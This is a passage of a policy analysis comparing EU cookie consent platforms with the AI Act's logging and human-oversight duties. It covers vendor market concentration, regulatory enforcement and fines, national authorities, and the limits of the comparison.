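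### What Article 12 leaves open

Article 12 mainly requires that a system be able to record relevant events, with a level of traceability that suits its intended purpose. Outside remote biometric identification, the provider therefore has several choices to make:

- whether one event is a whole application, a single processing step or a call to another company's service
- whether the log stores the CV itself or only a reference to it
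- whether settings such as the cut-off score belong in the log
- whether the system stops or carries on when logging fails.

These choices involve trade-offs. A log that stores every CV in full is a second database of personal data, which the employer has to protect and eventually delete. A log that stores only references is safer and cheaper, but it becomes useless when the original files change or disappear. Stopping the system whenever logging fails would protect the record but cause delays, and a hospital might reasonably choose differently from a recruiter. A harmonised standard could settle some of these points, which the article alone leaves open.

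A log entry for a rejected applicant might have every field filled in: the time, the model version, a reference to the CV, a score of 41 and the words "approved by reviewer 12". Four months later the applicant complains, and the employer tries to retrace the decision. The reference leads to a CV that the applicant has since updated. The supplier has changed the model without changing the version name. The employer has raised the cut-off score twice and kept no record of the earlier values, so nobody can tell whether 41 was just below the cut-off that day or far below it.

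The employer could still give an inspector a tidy file, but this entry doesn't explain the system's role in the decision. Article 86 of the act gives people affected by many high-risk decisions a right to a clear explanation of that role. To retrace the decision, the employer would need the exact input, the model and settings in use at the time, and the replies from any outside services. Even then, a system based on a language model may give a different answer to the same input, so the log would also have to contain the original output. Adding the model's written reasoning would be of limited help, because the UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

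The share of events that a log captures also doesn't reliably show how useful it is, because the missing events are rarely a random sample. Suppose an employer's system makes 100,000 decisions about applicants a year and switches to a simpler backup model when the main one fails, which happens in 1,000 cases. If the developers never connected the backup to the log, the log is still 99% complete. But the backup makes more mistakes, so it might account for half of the complaints, and the employer would have no record of the decisions behind them. Gaps like this are common because developers tend to build and test logging for the normal case.

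The first inspectors of AI logs will probably find that most companies have a log in the right format, but far fewer have one that matches what the system did. This forecast is based on how websites handled cookie refusals. After a refusal, 2% of sites stored the wrong answer, but at least 65% set tracking cookies. The gap may be smaller for AI, because companies use logs to repair their own systems and lose money when the logs are wrong, while website owners had no such reason to make refusals work. Bouhoula and colleagues blame ignored refusals on a mixture of ignorance and malice, and only the ignorance is likely to be as common among companies that keep AI logs.

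The entry for the human decision may be the least informative part of the log. A consent record shows that someone clicked, but not what they understood. Clarke and Mehrnezhad (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility*, tested 1,058 banners with a screen reader, which reads pages aloud to blind users. The screen reader announced only 39% of the banners as soon as the page loaded, and only 42% had descriptive button labels. A blind visitor who pressed an unclear button would leave the same record as someone who had read the whole banner.

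"Approved by reviewer 12" is just as hard to interpret, because the reviewer could have spent ten minutes on the full CV or two seconds on the score. Recording which documents the reviewer opened, and for how long, would help distinguish the two, but it would also let the employer monitor its reviewers minute by minute. Without these details, the employer would have to ask reviewer 12, who may have handled thousands of applications since.

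## How far the market is concentrated in a few vendors

A vendor that hosts its own script can change the banner on all its customers' websites at once, as Quantcast did in March 2021. The effect of such a change across Europe depends on how many websites share the vendor. Usercentrics, CookieYes and OneTrust supplied 38% of the vendor-made banners that Nouwens and colleagues found in 2024. On the archived websites that Dimova and colleagues studied, the top three vendors that year were Cookiebot, OneTrust and Google, with about 60% between them.

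### From a rare purchase to a common one

Few European websites used a consent platform before the GDPR. In 2020, Hils, Woods and Böhme estimated in *Measuring the Emergence of Consent Management on the Web* that adoption had doubled in the year to June 2019 and again in the year after. Moderately popular sites were the main buyers, while the 50 most popular tended to build their own banners. By 2024 the biggest sites were buying too, and Nouwens and colleagues found vendor-made banners most often among the top 100. The 2020 study tracked only six vendors, but better detection can't fully explain the change among the biggest sites, because three of those six were among the most used in the top 100 four years later.

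*Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (Jha, Trevisan and colleagues, 2024) followed 11,819 European websites from January 2015 to December 2023. The share using a consent platform rose from about 5% when the GDPR began to apply to 30% by early 2021 and 42% by late 2023. National rules explain some of the jumps. Italy's regulator required banners from June 2015, and by the end of 2017 the Italian vendor Iubenda had 90% of the country's market. In Germany, adoption rose from about 10% to 35% in the second half of 2020, after a federal court ruled in May that websites needed explicit consent.

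Fewer than 20 cookie consent vendors were active before the GDPR, and 35 were active by the end of 2019. Another 30 appeared in 2020, but fewer than ten appeared in the next three years. Of the 76 vendors that Jha and colleagues saw in use, 18 had closed or been bought by the end of 2023.

### An index of concentration

The combined share of the top three doesn't show how they divide it or what the rest of the market looks like. Competition authorities therefore use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which squares each vendor's percentage share and adds up the results:

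HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, and a market with ten equal vendors scores 1,000. US competition authorities currently treat a market between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Nouwens and colleagues list the number of banners for all 115 vendors they found. Their shares of those banners give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (the sum of squared percentage shares) of 693, which counts as unconcentrated. The three largest vendors contribute 17.26² + 12.45² + 8.03² ≈ 517 points, and the other 112 contribute 176.

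Dimova and colleagues give fewer figures. They put the combined share of the top three at 61.85%, but the separate shares (23.81%, 20.03% and 15.88%) add up to 59.72%. The only other share they give for 2024 is 5.94%, for the open-source script Cookies Consent. These four shares contribute 1,256 points to the index. If each site used only one vendor, the remaining 14 vendors would bring the index to between about 1,340 and 1,610.

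Google's 15.88% is an upper bound because it includes every site that loaded files from Google's Funding Choices, a tool that some sites use only to show messages to visitors with ad blockers. But the market would count as moderately concentrated even without Google, because the other three known shares contribute 1,003 points.

The same formula works for single countries, but Nouwens and colleagues report only the top three vendors in each, so the national figures below are minimums.

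| Sample, 2024 | Share of the top three | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Nouwens and colleagues, all 115 vendors | 37.7% | 693 |
| The same data, 18 largest vendors only | 46.6% | 1,042 |
| Dimova and colleagues, 18 vendors | 59.7% | at least 1,256 |
| Romania | 36.4% | at least 448 |
| Denmark | 63.7% | at least 1,671 |
| Netherlands | 59.8% | at least 2,209 |

### Why one market looks fragmented and the other doesn't

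Much of the difference comes from the vendors that Dimova and colleagues could not recognise. Leaving out a small vendor removes its customers from the total and raises every other vendor's share. If Nouwens and colleagues had counted only their 18 largest vendors, their index would have been 1,042, about halfway to the other team's result.

The way each team recognised vendors probably also affected the shares it found. Dimova and colleagues relied partly on the requests a page sends to a vendor's servers, and a plug-in that runs on the website's own server may send none. Nouwens and colleagues looked for traces of each vendor in the banner's code, and found that the plug-in vendors CookieYes and Complianz supplied 18% of all vendor-made banners. They also counted Google only when one of its banners was on the page, and found a share of 1.8%. Jha and colleagues counted requests to Google's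 servers, and found a share of 7.4% in Europe.

The websites also differed. All those in the archive had been online since at least 2018, and older organisations may be more inclined than newer ones to pay for a full-service platform.

For Europe as a whole, 693 is the better estimate because it is based on far more websites and vendors. But regulators are national, and some oversee much more concentrated markets. In the Netherlands, Usercentrics supplies 46% of vendor-made banners, which is enough on its own to put the Dutch index well above the threshold for high concentration. Denmark's top three vendors have a larger combined share, but its minimum index is lower because Usercentrics (31%) and the Danish vendor Cookie Information (26%) have similar shares. Local vendors like Cookie Information are one reason Europe looks fragmented. Iubenda, for example, has 29% of the Italian market,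 which adds over 800 points to the index there, but only 1.9% of the European market, which adds fewer than four.

The market has become less concentrated by this index, although Dimova and colleagues describe it as consolidating. In 2018, Cookies Consent, a free script, was on 53% of the sites in their sample that used any platform, and that share alone adds more than 2,800 points to the index. Companies that charge a subscription have since replaced it as the market leaders.

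### How some vendors got big

A free version brings in customers quickly. CookieYes, which has one, is the second-largest vendor in the 2024 crawl. But free products don't necessarily keep their customers. Cookies Consent fell from about 700 sites in 2018 to about 270 in 2024, while the number of sites using any platform more than tripled.

Other vendors grew through acquisitions. Usercentrics took over Cookiebot in 2021, and Jha and colleagues attribute part of OneTrust's rise to 29% of the European market to its acquisition of CookieLaw and CookiePro. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two shares, so buying a small competitor barely changes it. If Usercentrics bought OneTrust, the index for the 2024 crawl would rise by 277 points.

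Some website owners never choose a consent platform, because one comes with their shop software. Shoptet, a Czech shop system, supplies 17% of vendor-made banners in Slovakia and 14% in the Czech Republic, and its competitor Shoper supplies 11% in Poland. But across all 31 countries, Shopify, Shoptet and Shoper together supply only 3%. Bundling makes the banner market resemble the market for the software the banner comes with, and many shop systems in Europe are national.

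Google influences the market beyond its own share. Since January 2024, it has required publishers that use AdSense, Ad Manager or AdMob to show ads to people in the European Economic Area or the UK to use a consent platform it has certified. To be certified, a platform must support the advertising industry's Transparency and Consent Framework. A new vendor that wants news sites as customers therefore needs approval from Google, which offers a competing product that publishers can turn on inside its advertising tools.

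The certification rule covers only websites that earn money from Google's ads. In the crawl of August and September 2024, Nouwens and colleagues identified 11.7% of vendor-made banners through the framework's standard function. Most website owners in their sample seem not to have needed a platform that supports the framework, so the rule can't explain much of the overall concentration, though it probably matters a great deal to newspapers.

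### The oversight product market in late 2026

The research firm Gartner published two very different forecasts of the AI governance market's size in 2026. In February, *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (Gartner, 2026) forecast spending on AI governance of $492 million in 2026 and more than $1 billion by 2030. In August, Gartner (2026) forecast $275 million for AI governance platforms in 2026 and $462 million in 2027.

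The February and August figures are more likely to cover different products than to reflect a downward revision, because their growth rates also differ. Going from $492 million to $1 billion by 2030 requires about 19% growth a year, while the August forecast has spending rising 68% in 2027 alone. The August table covers "securing AI", a category that Gartner tracks within security software, according to Software Strategies Blog. The February figure may come from a forecast of spending on data for AI. Werner, in *Gartner*, and *AI Governance Platforms Market Set to Exceed $1 Billion by 2030* (2026) both reported the $492 million as spending on "AI data governance", which means controlling the quality and use of the data that goes into AI systems.

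Gartner does have such a category. According to Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner 4Q25* (2026), AI data governance made up 11% of Gartner's "AI data" market in 2024 and will make up 13% in 2029. Gartner (2026) put that market at $3.1 billion for this year, and $492 million would be 16% of it. The figures don't match exactly. The same forecast puts AI data governance at $1.89 billion in 2029, so "more than $1 billion by 2030" would be a surprisingly low figure to give for it.

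The $275 million figure for spending on governance platforms is the better guide, but it leaves out other oversight products. The August table lists $433 million separately for "AI usage control", which roughly corresponds to the controls on staff use of AI. Companies are therefore spending more on monitoring how employees use chatbots than on governance platforms. The table doesn't list logging or review tools separately.

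All these sums are small. In July, Gartner (2026) forecast spending of $64 billion on AI models and platforms in 2026, more than 200 times the spending on governance platforms. Consent and preference management, the category closest to consent platforms, was worth about $810 million in 2025, according to Software Strategies Blog.

The market is crowded for its size. Holistic AI, a vendor, quotes Gartner as saying that over 100 companies advertise AI governance products and that few meet the needs of large organisations. Fewer than 20 vendors sold consent platforms before the GDPR applied. If AI governance vendors disappear at the rate Jha and colleagues observed, about a quarter will close or be bought within a few years, and some of their customers will need to move their logs to another product.

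Nobody has published the market shares needed to calculate an HHI. The closest thing is Gartner's June ranking of 13 governance platforms. IBM's *Gartner Magic Quadrant for AI Governance Platforms 2026* lists them, and they include large business software companies (IBM, ServiceNow and SAP) and specialists such as Credo AI and Saidot. Gartner scores vendors on their vision and their ability to carry it out, so a high position doesn't prove that a company has many customers.

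OneTrust is also in the ranking, as a "Visionary", a label for vendors that score better on vision than on execution. It can offer an AI inventory to the legal departments that already buy its consent banners, and those customers may rather add a module than vet a new supplier. Truyo, another privacy software company, is among the ranking's leaders. A company that bought a weak banner from a privacy vendor could therefore buy AI oversight from the same vendor.

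Larger companies have also been entering the market through acquisitions. The data company Snowflake announced in May 2024 that it would acquire TruEra, which made tools for evaluating and monitoring AI applications. In March 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave announced a deal to acquire Weights & Biases, whose software records how developers train models and what their applications do. Veeam, a backup software company, said in October 2025 that it would pay $1.725 billion for Securiti AI, which sold consent management as well as AI governance products.

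Gartner expects further consolidation. In its August release, it predicts that major vendors will keep their lead in governance platforms by adding AI features to systems their customers already use, and that large security companies will buy start-ups in other segments. In its February release, it warns that consolidation could hold back innovation and leave buyers with products that no longer suit them.

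### Whether cloud and model companies will dominate

A company that runs an AI model for its customers already handles every request and reply, so it can offer logging as a setting, with no new contract and nothing to install, much as Shoptet offers a cookie banner to its shops. An employer that uses a single cloud company for its AI systems would have little reason to buy a separate logging tool.

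Being part of a dominant platform doesn't guarantee a product a large market share. Google's consent tool is part of the dominant advertising system, but no study puts its share of the European market above 16%. Many websites don't sell advertising, so they never encounter it. A cloud company has a similar limit because it logs only what passes through its own service. A recruitment system, for example, may rely on several suppliers, and the recruiter may make the decision in another program.

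Concentration will probably differ by type of product. Basic event logs will likely go to the few companies that run the models, because those companies already hold the data. Review screens will more likely come with the software people already use for work, so their market should look like the market for recruitment, lending or hospital software. This forecast is based on shop systems, whose cookie banners are common in some countries and rare elsewhere. Governance platforms leave the most room for independent vendors because they have to cover systems from many suppliers, though IBM, ServiceNow and SAP have the advantage of existing customers.

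A large model company could also require its customers to use certified logging products, as Google did with consent platforms. Google had a commercial reason to insist, because it needs a valid consent signal to sell personalised ads. A model company has less to lose from a customer's poor records, unless courts or regulators begin to hold it responsible for them.

### One change, many customers

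Faults in the consent banner from illow.io, a medium-sized vendor, affected many customers' websites at the same time, and the company corrected each fault by changing its own product. Jha and colleagues, two of whom worked for illow.io, analysed answers to its banners on more than 6,000 websites. Until August 2022, the banner gave European visitors no button for refusing all cookies. For some months after that, closing the new banner with the "X" still counted as accepting them all.

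Larger vendors could have a much greater effect. If every banner from Usercentrics, CookieYes and OneTrust had passed the test for minimal compliance in 2024, the pass rate for all European banners would have been 35% instead of 15%. Most banners would still have failed, because the three vendors supply only a quarter of all banners once those built in-house are included. Nouwens and colleagues nevertheless recommend that regulators treat vendors as points of leverage.

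Market share overstates how far a fix would reach, because not every vendor can update its customers' websites. A plug-in or an open-source script changes only when the website owner installs the new version, and some owners never will. The same will be true of oversight products that companies run on their own servers.

Concentration also changes how widely failures spread, even when the average number of affected employers stays the same. Suppose 1,000 employers buy logging tools, and each tool has a 10% chance of a serious gap. If 100 vendors have ten customers each, the gaps will usually affect between 70 and 130 employers. If one vendor serves them all, there is a 90% chance that nobody is affected and a 10% chance that everyone is. An inspector would have to test 100 products to find all the gaps in the first market, but only one in the second.

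A concentrated market in consent banners is attractive to a regulator willing to test the main products. Concentration is riskier for AI logs, because a fix can't restore missing entries. If one product held the logs for most employers in a sector, a gap that went unnoticed for a year would leave rejected applicants across that sector without a record to challenge.

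## What enforcement changed

Regulators have mostly enforced the cookie rules against website owners rather than the vendors of consent platforms. They have fined a few very large companies, warned the owners of popular sites and published guidance for everyone else. Reject options became more common after several of these actions, though it is hard to tell how much of the rise each caused.

### The French fines of December 2021

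On 31 December 2021, the French data protection authority, CNIL, fined Google €150 million and Meta €60 million. Both companies let visitors accept cookies with one click but made them click several times to refuse. Google announced a new banner in April 2022 and introduced it across the EU, and Meta made similar changes outside France too.

Other French sites followed. In the web archive that Dimova and colleagues studied, 16.1% more French sites had a reject option by March 2022, and another 21.7% added one by September. They suggest that some owners reacted to the fines at once, while others waited to see what Google would do. Only 81 French sites in the archive had a banner throughout, so these percentages represent a few dozen sites at most. Across all 30 countries, only 7.5% more sites added a reject option in all of 2022, so the French rise probably wasn't just part of the general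 trend.

CNIL had published its recommendations on cookies in 2020 and given companies until March 2021 to follow them. Neither the publication nor the deadline produced a comparable rise. Many French website owners therefore had clear instructions for at least nine months before they acted. The guidance may still have mattered, because it told owners what to change once the fines had frightened them.

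A second, slightly larger rise came between December 2023 and September 2024, when 8.8% more sites across the 30 countries added a reject option. No single fine explains it. Dimova and colleagues mention guidelines from European data protection authorities in autumn 2023, but those addressed which tracking techniques the cookie rule covers, not whether banners need a reject button. Google's requirement that publishers use a certified consent platform took effect in January 2024 and may have led some owners to replace or reconfigure their banners.

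CNIL has since imposed larger fines. In September 2025, it fined Google €325 million over adverts in Gmail and cookies set when people created accounts, and fined the fashion retailer Shein €150 million over cookies set without valid consent. Other website owners may find these cases harder to learn from. In 2022, anyone could see the extra button on Google's new banner and copy it, but an owner whose site ignores refusals may not know that it does.

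### Letters with a deadline

In May 2021, the privacy group noyb tried to reach many website owners at once by sending draft complaints to OneTrust's customers. The owners had a month to fix their cookie banners before noyb went to the authorities.

Dimova and colleagues count 42% of sites as fixed by August, but those sites can't all have become fully compliant. That would have left only about 300 sites to complain about, and noyb then filed 422 formal complaints. The 42% is more likely the share of individual faults that were fixed, with many owners correcting one and leaving another.

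The wider effect is also uncertain. The share of OneTrust banners in the archive with a reject option rose by 14 percentage points by December 2022, after another 226 complaints from noyb, but few of these sites can have received a letter. The 2024 crawl by Nouwens and colleagues found OneTrust on about 9,100 sites, so 500 letters would have reached only about 5% of them. OneTrust had fewer customers in 2021, but most of the rise probably came from owners who had only heard of the complaints, or from the general improvement in 2022.

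The ICO, the British regulator, sent similar letters and had the power to fine. In November 2023, it warned 53 of the UK's 100 most visited websites and gave them 30 days to comply. By the end of January 2024, 38 of them (72%) had changed their banners and four more had promised to. A year later, the ICO announced a review of the top 1,000 sites. It had already checked the first 200 and raised concerns with 134.

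The first round of letters had little effect on the rest of the British web. In August and September 2024, only 42% of banners on popular .uk sites had a reject option on the first screen, slightly below the European average of 45%. Large sites receive a disproportionate share of visits, though, so a sweep of the top 100 protects more people than a sweep of 100 typical sites would.

### Acting at a central point

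A regulator can reach more banners by changing something that many websites share. The closest example is the Belgian authority's February 2022 decision against IAB Europe, the trade association behind the advertising industry's consent framework. The authority fined the association €250,000, far less than the French fines, and ordered it to bring the framework into line with the GDPR. Version 2.2 of the framework, released in 2023, limited the use of legitimate interest.

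About 13,000 of the banners in the 2024 crawl used the framework, so the new version affected far more sites than noyb or the ICO had written to. But the decision took years of litigation, and the new version didn't require a reject option on the first screen.

No regulator seems to have done the same with the default settings of a large consent vendor. Vendors responded weakly when their customers were fined, which suggests that they would need direct pressure.

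### Two studies that seem to disagree

The statistics on fines and guidance look contradictory. Dimova and colleagues compared 23 countries and found that reject options were more common where regulators had handled more cookie cases (r = 0.42) and where they had published guidance (r = 0.62). An r of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect positive one. Nouwens and colleagues analysed individual websites in 31 countries and found that guidance raised minimal compliance by only 2.8 percentage points and that a history of fines had no significant effect (p = 0.357). If fines had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about 36% of the time.

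On guidance, the underlying data are much closer than these results suggest. Dimova and colleagues list 13 countries with guidance and ten without. Nouwens and colleagues mark 17 countries whose regulators had issued guidance and imposed fines, which leaves 14 others. Both papers publish enough country figures to compare the two groups directly:

| Measure, 2024 | Countries with guidance | Other countries | Gap in percentage points |
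|---|---|---|---|
| Dimova and colleagues: reject option on any screen, average of countries | 38% | 24% | 15 |
| Nouwens and colleagues: reject option on the first screen | 51% | 35% | 16 |
| Nouwens and colleagues: banners that were minimally compliant | 18% | 11% | 7 |
| Nouwens and colleagues: the same, as a share of all targeted sites | 12% | 6% | 5 |
| Nouwens and colleagues: the same, adjusted for vendor, popularity and fines | – | – | 2.8 |

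The two studies show almost the same gap for reject options. The gap is smaller for minimal compliance, at 7 points, because few banners anywhere pass that test. It shrinks further when the calculation includes sites where the crawler found no banner, since those sites can't pass.

The last reduction, from 5 points to 2.8, comes from the statistical adjustment, which may remove part of the guidance's effect. Suppose new guidance prompts a website owner to replace a CookieYes banner with a better one from OneTrust. The analysis then attributes the improvement to OneTrust rather than the regulator. If better vendors merely happen to be popular in countries with guidance, 2.8 is the fairer figure. The data don't show whether guidance led owners to switch vendors.

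Country averages also make a relationship look stronger than it is for individual sites. An r of 0.62 means guidance accounts for about 38% (0.62 squared) of the variation between country averages. The 16-point gap in the second row accounts for only about 2.5% of the variation between individual banners, because every country has many banners with a reject option and many without.

### Why the evidence on fines is thin

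Nouwens and colleagues recorded whether a country had a history of fines, not how large or recent they were. Dimova and colleagues list €25,000 in cookie-related fines for Hungary and €645 million for France, a difference this measure misses. Nouwens and colleagues also note that no complete official record of fines exists and that authorities don't publish them all. They warn against taking their result as proof that fines are ineffective.

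The case counts behind the 0.42 are also rough, because some of the cases have little to do with cookie banners. Ireland's four cases total €225 million, exactly the amount the Irish authority fined WhatsApp in 2021, mainly over the information WhatsApp gave users about their data.

The correlation also depends on the date. The published r of 0.42 matches the value calculated from the share of banners with a reject option in September 2024. With the six-year averages from the same table, r falls to about 0.38, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance with 23 countries.

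Some countries don't fit the pattern. In Denmark, 61% of banners had a reject option, the highest share in the archive, but there were no recorded cookie fines. Slovakia reached 43% with no recorded cases, fines or guidance. The Netherlands has had guidance since 2019 and has 14 recorded cases, but only 26% of its banners had a reject option.

### What could explain the link

Countries where people care more about privacy may have both active regulators and careful website owners, without either having influenced the other. Neither study can rule this out. Changes in national law are another possible cause. The Czech Republic replaced its opt-out rule for cookies with an opt-in rule on 1 January 2022, and reject options became much more common there at about the same time as in France.

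Comparisons between countries can also miss the effect of a successful fine. When CNIL fined Google, Google changed its banner throughout the EU, and website owners in countries with inactive regulators could read the same news as those in France. If sites in every country had improved equally, the comparison would have shown no effect. Dimova and colleagues suggest that such spillover helped Slovakia.

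The 2.8 points are also less certain than they appear. Nouwens and colleagues seem to treat about 270,000 websites as independent observations, but guidance varies only by country, and there are 31 countries. If Spain's sites do well for a reason unrelated to guidance, the analysis counts that one coincidence thousands of times.

Research on the GDPR in general has similar gaps. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies published up to March 2022 and found the evidence widely scattered. It argues that common measures, such as how many cases authorities resolve and how much they fine, give only limited insight into how the law works.

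The French episode is better evidence than either cross-country analysis, because the same sites changed soon after a known event and changed more than sites elsewhere. It suggests that a large, well-publicised fine can lead many owners who were not fined to change their sites, provided they can see what to change. Guidance probably helps too, but the evidence is too weak to estimate reliably how much.

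### When regulators contradict each other

National authorities have given website owners conflicting instructions. In France, closing a banner without choosing counts as a refusal, but the Swedish authority takes the opposite view. CNIL, the French authority, requires a reject option on the same screen as the accept button, but under Italian guidance quoted by Dimova and colleagues, a visitor's first action on a site "may never consist in refusing such consent".

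An owner who followed the Italian text literally could break the French rule. A company with sites in both countries has to maintain two banners or use the stricter one everywhere, and a small company may just keep the banner its vendor supplied. Conflicting guidance also affects the measurements. The crawler that Nouwens and colleagues used counted a "close" button as a way to accept, so a French banner that treated closing as refusal could fail their test even though it followed the French regulator's advice.

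Similar conflicts could easily arise under the AI Act. One national authority could require logs to name the recruiter who approved a rejection, and another could object to this as needless monitoring of staff. A vendor selling in both countries would have to offer a setting for each, and many customers would never change the default.

EU bodies can reduce such differences, but their powers vary. Data protection authorities must cooperate on cross-border cases, and their joint board can issue guidance and opinions. *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a European Parliament briefing (Marcelin, 2026), cites researchers who say that the equivalent body for the AI Act, the European AI Board, only advises and coordinates. Harmonised standards could do more because they give every country the same technical text, but the standards on logging and human oversight aren't finished.

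### Who will enforce the high-risk duties

National market surveillance authorities are the main enforcers of the duties for high-risk AI systems. EU product safety law already uses this type of regulator for goods such as toys and machinery. The authorities can monitor systems remotely, inspect providers' documents, data sets and source code, require corrections and impose penalties, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them.

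Each country had to appoint at least one such authority by 2 August 2025, along with a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify some systems before sale. Most missed the deadline. On 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted nine member states that had appointed both kinds of authority. Another 12 had appointed one or were still working on legislation, and six had appointed none. Of the five most populous countries, Italy had appointed both, while Germany, France, Spain and Poland were still waiting for parts of their legislation.

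Even the institute's count of nine may be too high, because it includes Denmark. A Danish law naming the authorities took effect in August 2025, but *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), an August report in the Danish newspaper B.T., describes the country as still lacking a national supervisor. The 2025 law may cover only some of the act's rules.

Countries have also organised enforcement very differently. Cyprus has given all of it to its communications commissioner. Ireland has divided market surveillance among 15 existing bodies, and a Dutch draft law proposes ten. A specialist body such as a financial regulator already knows the banks it supervises, but three Irish authorities could each examine a logging product sold to banks, hospitals and recruiters without ever having discussed it with one another.

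All 27 countries have at least named the public bodies that protect fundamental rights. These bodies can request documents that the act requires companies to keep. An equality body investigating discrimination in hiring could use this power before its country's market surveillance authority is ready.

Little is known about how many people will do this work. The European Commission's *Article 70* requires member states to give their authorities adequate money, staff and infrastructure, but the act sets no minimum number of inspectors. The best-known staffing figure is for the Commission's AI Office, which had 36 people in its model evaluation unit in July, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. They supervise general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, not an employer's recruitment software. The AI Office has a role in high-risk systems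 only in special cases, chiefly when a company builds the system on its own general-purpose model.

### How large the fines can be

The AI Act caps fines at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, €15 million or 3% for breaches of the high-risk duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving an authority incorrect or misleading information. General-purpose model providers face a separate cap, also €15 million or 3%, which the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

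The maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts for a large company and the lower for a small or medium-sized one. For the employer that saves €150,000 a year through nominal review, a 1% annual chance of a €15 million fine would cancel the saving. But if that employer is a medium-sized recruitment firm with a turnover of €20 million, it risks at most €600,000, so the annual chance would have to be 25% to cancel the same saving.

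The chance of a fine also depends on whether an authority exists to impose it. The act leaves detailed penalty rules to member states, so a country without an implementing law may be unable to fine anyone when the duties start to apply.

### Which methods suit the AI Act

A market surveillance authority could copy the ICO and inspect the largest users of high-risk AI. But a crawler can check a banner in seconds, while an inspector would have to request an employer's logs, compare them with real decisions and talk to reviewers. If this took five working days per employer, inspecting 1,000 employers would take about 23 inspectors a full year. Few of the new authorities are likely to have that many people for one sector.

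Anyone may complain, so mass complaints are legally possible, but evidence is hard to get. noyb could find faults in 500 banners without anyone's permission, whereas a rejected job applicant can't see whether the employer kept a log or whether a recruiter read the CV. Complaints will probably arrive one at a time, from people who have some sign that something went wrong.

Large fines against well-known companies would be easier to copy from the cookie market. For other employers to learn from them, the authority would have to publish what each company did wrong, for example that its log didn't record the cut-off score or that its reviewers had ten seconds per case. A decision that gave only the article breached and the amount of the fine would frighten other employers without telling them what to fix.

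The AI Act's structure most favours action against the provider of a widely used system. The provider is responsible for the system's design, and a correction to the product can reach every customer. About three inspectors could test 20 widely used recruitment systems in a year, spending 30 days on each. If a system presents a risk and its provider doesn't correct it, the authority can restrict it and notify the other member states. Unless another member state or the Commission objects within three months, the other authorities must act against the system too. One competent authority could therefore protect people in countries where enforcement has barely begun.

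This approach doesn't cover older systems that the grace period exempts. A provider also can't give a customer's reviewers more time or the confidence to overrule their manager, so someone still has to inspect at least a small sample of employers. Logging tools that employers buy separately are harder to reach this way, because the vendor is often not the provider of the AI system.

A few countries will probably do most of the enforcement of the high-risk duties in the first years, as happened with cookies. Spain, France and Belgium account for 151 of the 287 cookie cases that Dimova and colleagues found, while four of the 23 countries have none. The late appointment of AI authorities also suggests this pattern. If the few countries that enforce the duties focus on providers, employers elsewhere will get better software, but nobody may check whether their reviewers use it properly.

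## Where the comparison fails and what to expect of AI oversight products

Some differences between consent banners and AI logs, and between the laws behind them, are reasons to expect more compliance from employers than from website owners, and others are reasons to expect less. Anyone can look at a banner, but an employer's logs are on private servers. Logs are also useful to the company that keeps them. The AI Act uses methods from product safety law, and its heaviest duties apply to far fewer organisations than the cookie rules do. New York City has regulated hiring algorithms since July 2023, and the AI Act's duty to mark AI-generated content began to apply in August 2026. Early measurements under both rules help show how much each difference matters.

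### Public banners and private logs

Mass complaints and cheap sweeps put pressure on website owners, but they won't work on logs that outsiders can't see. This lowers the forecast, though perhaps not by much, because 85% of banners failed the test for minimal compliance even though anyone could see them.

Private logs do more to limit what outsiders can find out, as the dispute over text watermarks shows. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its new Claude models watermark all the text they write. When several words would do, the model slightly favours those chosen by a secret key, and a detector with the same key counts how often they appear. Some users objected that the watermark lowers quality or identifies them, and Anthropic said it does neither.

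Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, sorted these claims by the evidence that would settle them. Outsiders could fully check only one assurance by testing the product itself, that the watermark adds no hidden characters or extra billable text. That assurance held up. They can't check whether Anthropic could trace a text to a customer, because that depends on whether each customer has a separate key, which no outside test can show.

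Nemecek and colleagues also tested an open-source version of the method on two public models. The mark changed the quality of prose no more than a different random starting point did. In code, the mark was barely detectable, and it lowered correctness by three percentage points on one model and had no measurable effect on the other. These results describe the method, but the settings Anthropic uses remain unknown. Likewise, a researcher can find that a logging product works well in the laboratory without knowing how a particular employer has configured it.

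The first published compliance rates for AI logs will therefore have to come from authorities with legal powers or from employers who volunteer. Those volunteers probably comply more than the average employer, so a survey of them would overstate compliance.

### What the buyer gets from a log

The best reason to expect higher compliance with logging duties than with the cookie rules is that employers can use their logs, while website owners gain almost nothing from a reject option that works. An employer can use its logs to find out why a ranking system suddenly rejects everyone with a foreign degree, to trace an intruder, or to defend itself against a discrimination claim.

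However, these uses don't need everything the act requires. An engineer looking for a fault may need only last week's errors, and a security team mostly wants to know who had access. Only legal defence needs a complete record of each decision, and it can also give an employer a reason to record less, because a log showing that a reviewer approved 200 rejections at two seconds each would mainly help the applicant's lawyer. Employers will probably keep good records of what their systems did but record little about their reviewers' work.

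Proper human review offers the buyer less, because it takes staff time even in the many cases where the reviewer agrees with the system.

### Checks before sale

No one had to test a consent banner before it went live, but the provider of a high-risk AI system must complete a conformity assessment before selling it. The provider must show that the system meets the act's requirements, prepare technical documentation and sign a declaration. For most Annex III uses, including recruitment, Article 43 lets the provider carry out the assessment without an outside body.

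Even a self-assessment should help, because someone has to sign a statement that an authority may later show to be false. The assessment will probably improve the provider's documents more than the system's behaviour. It does little to make deployers meet their duties, since an employer can assign a reviewer 200 cases a day without an assessment.

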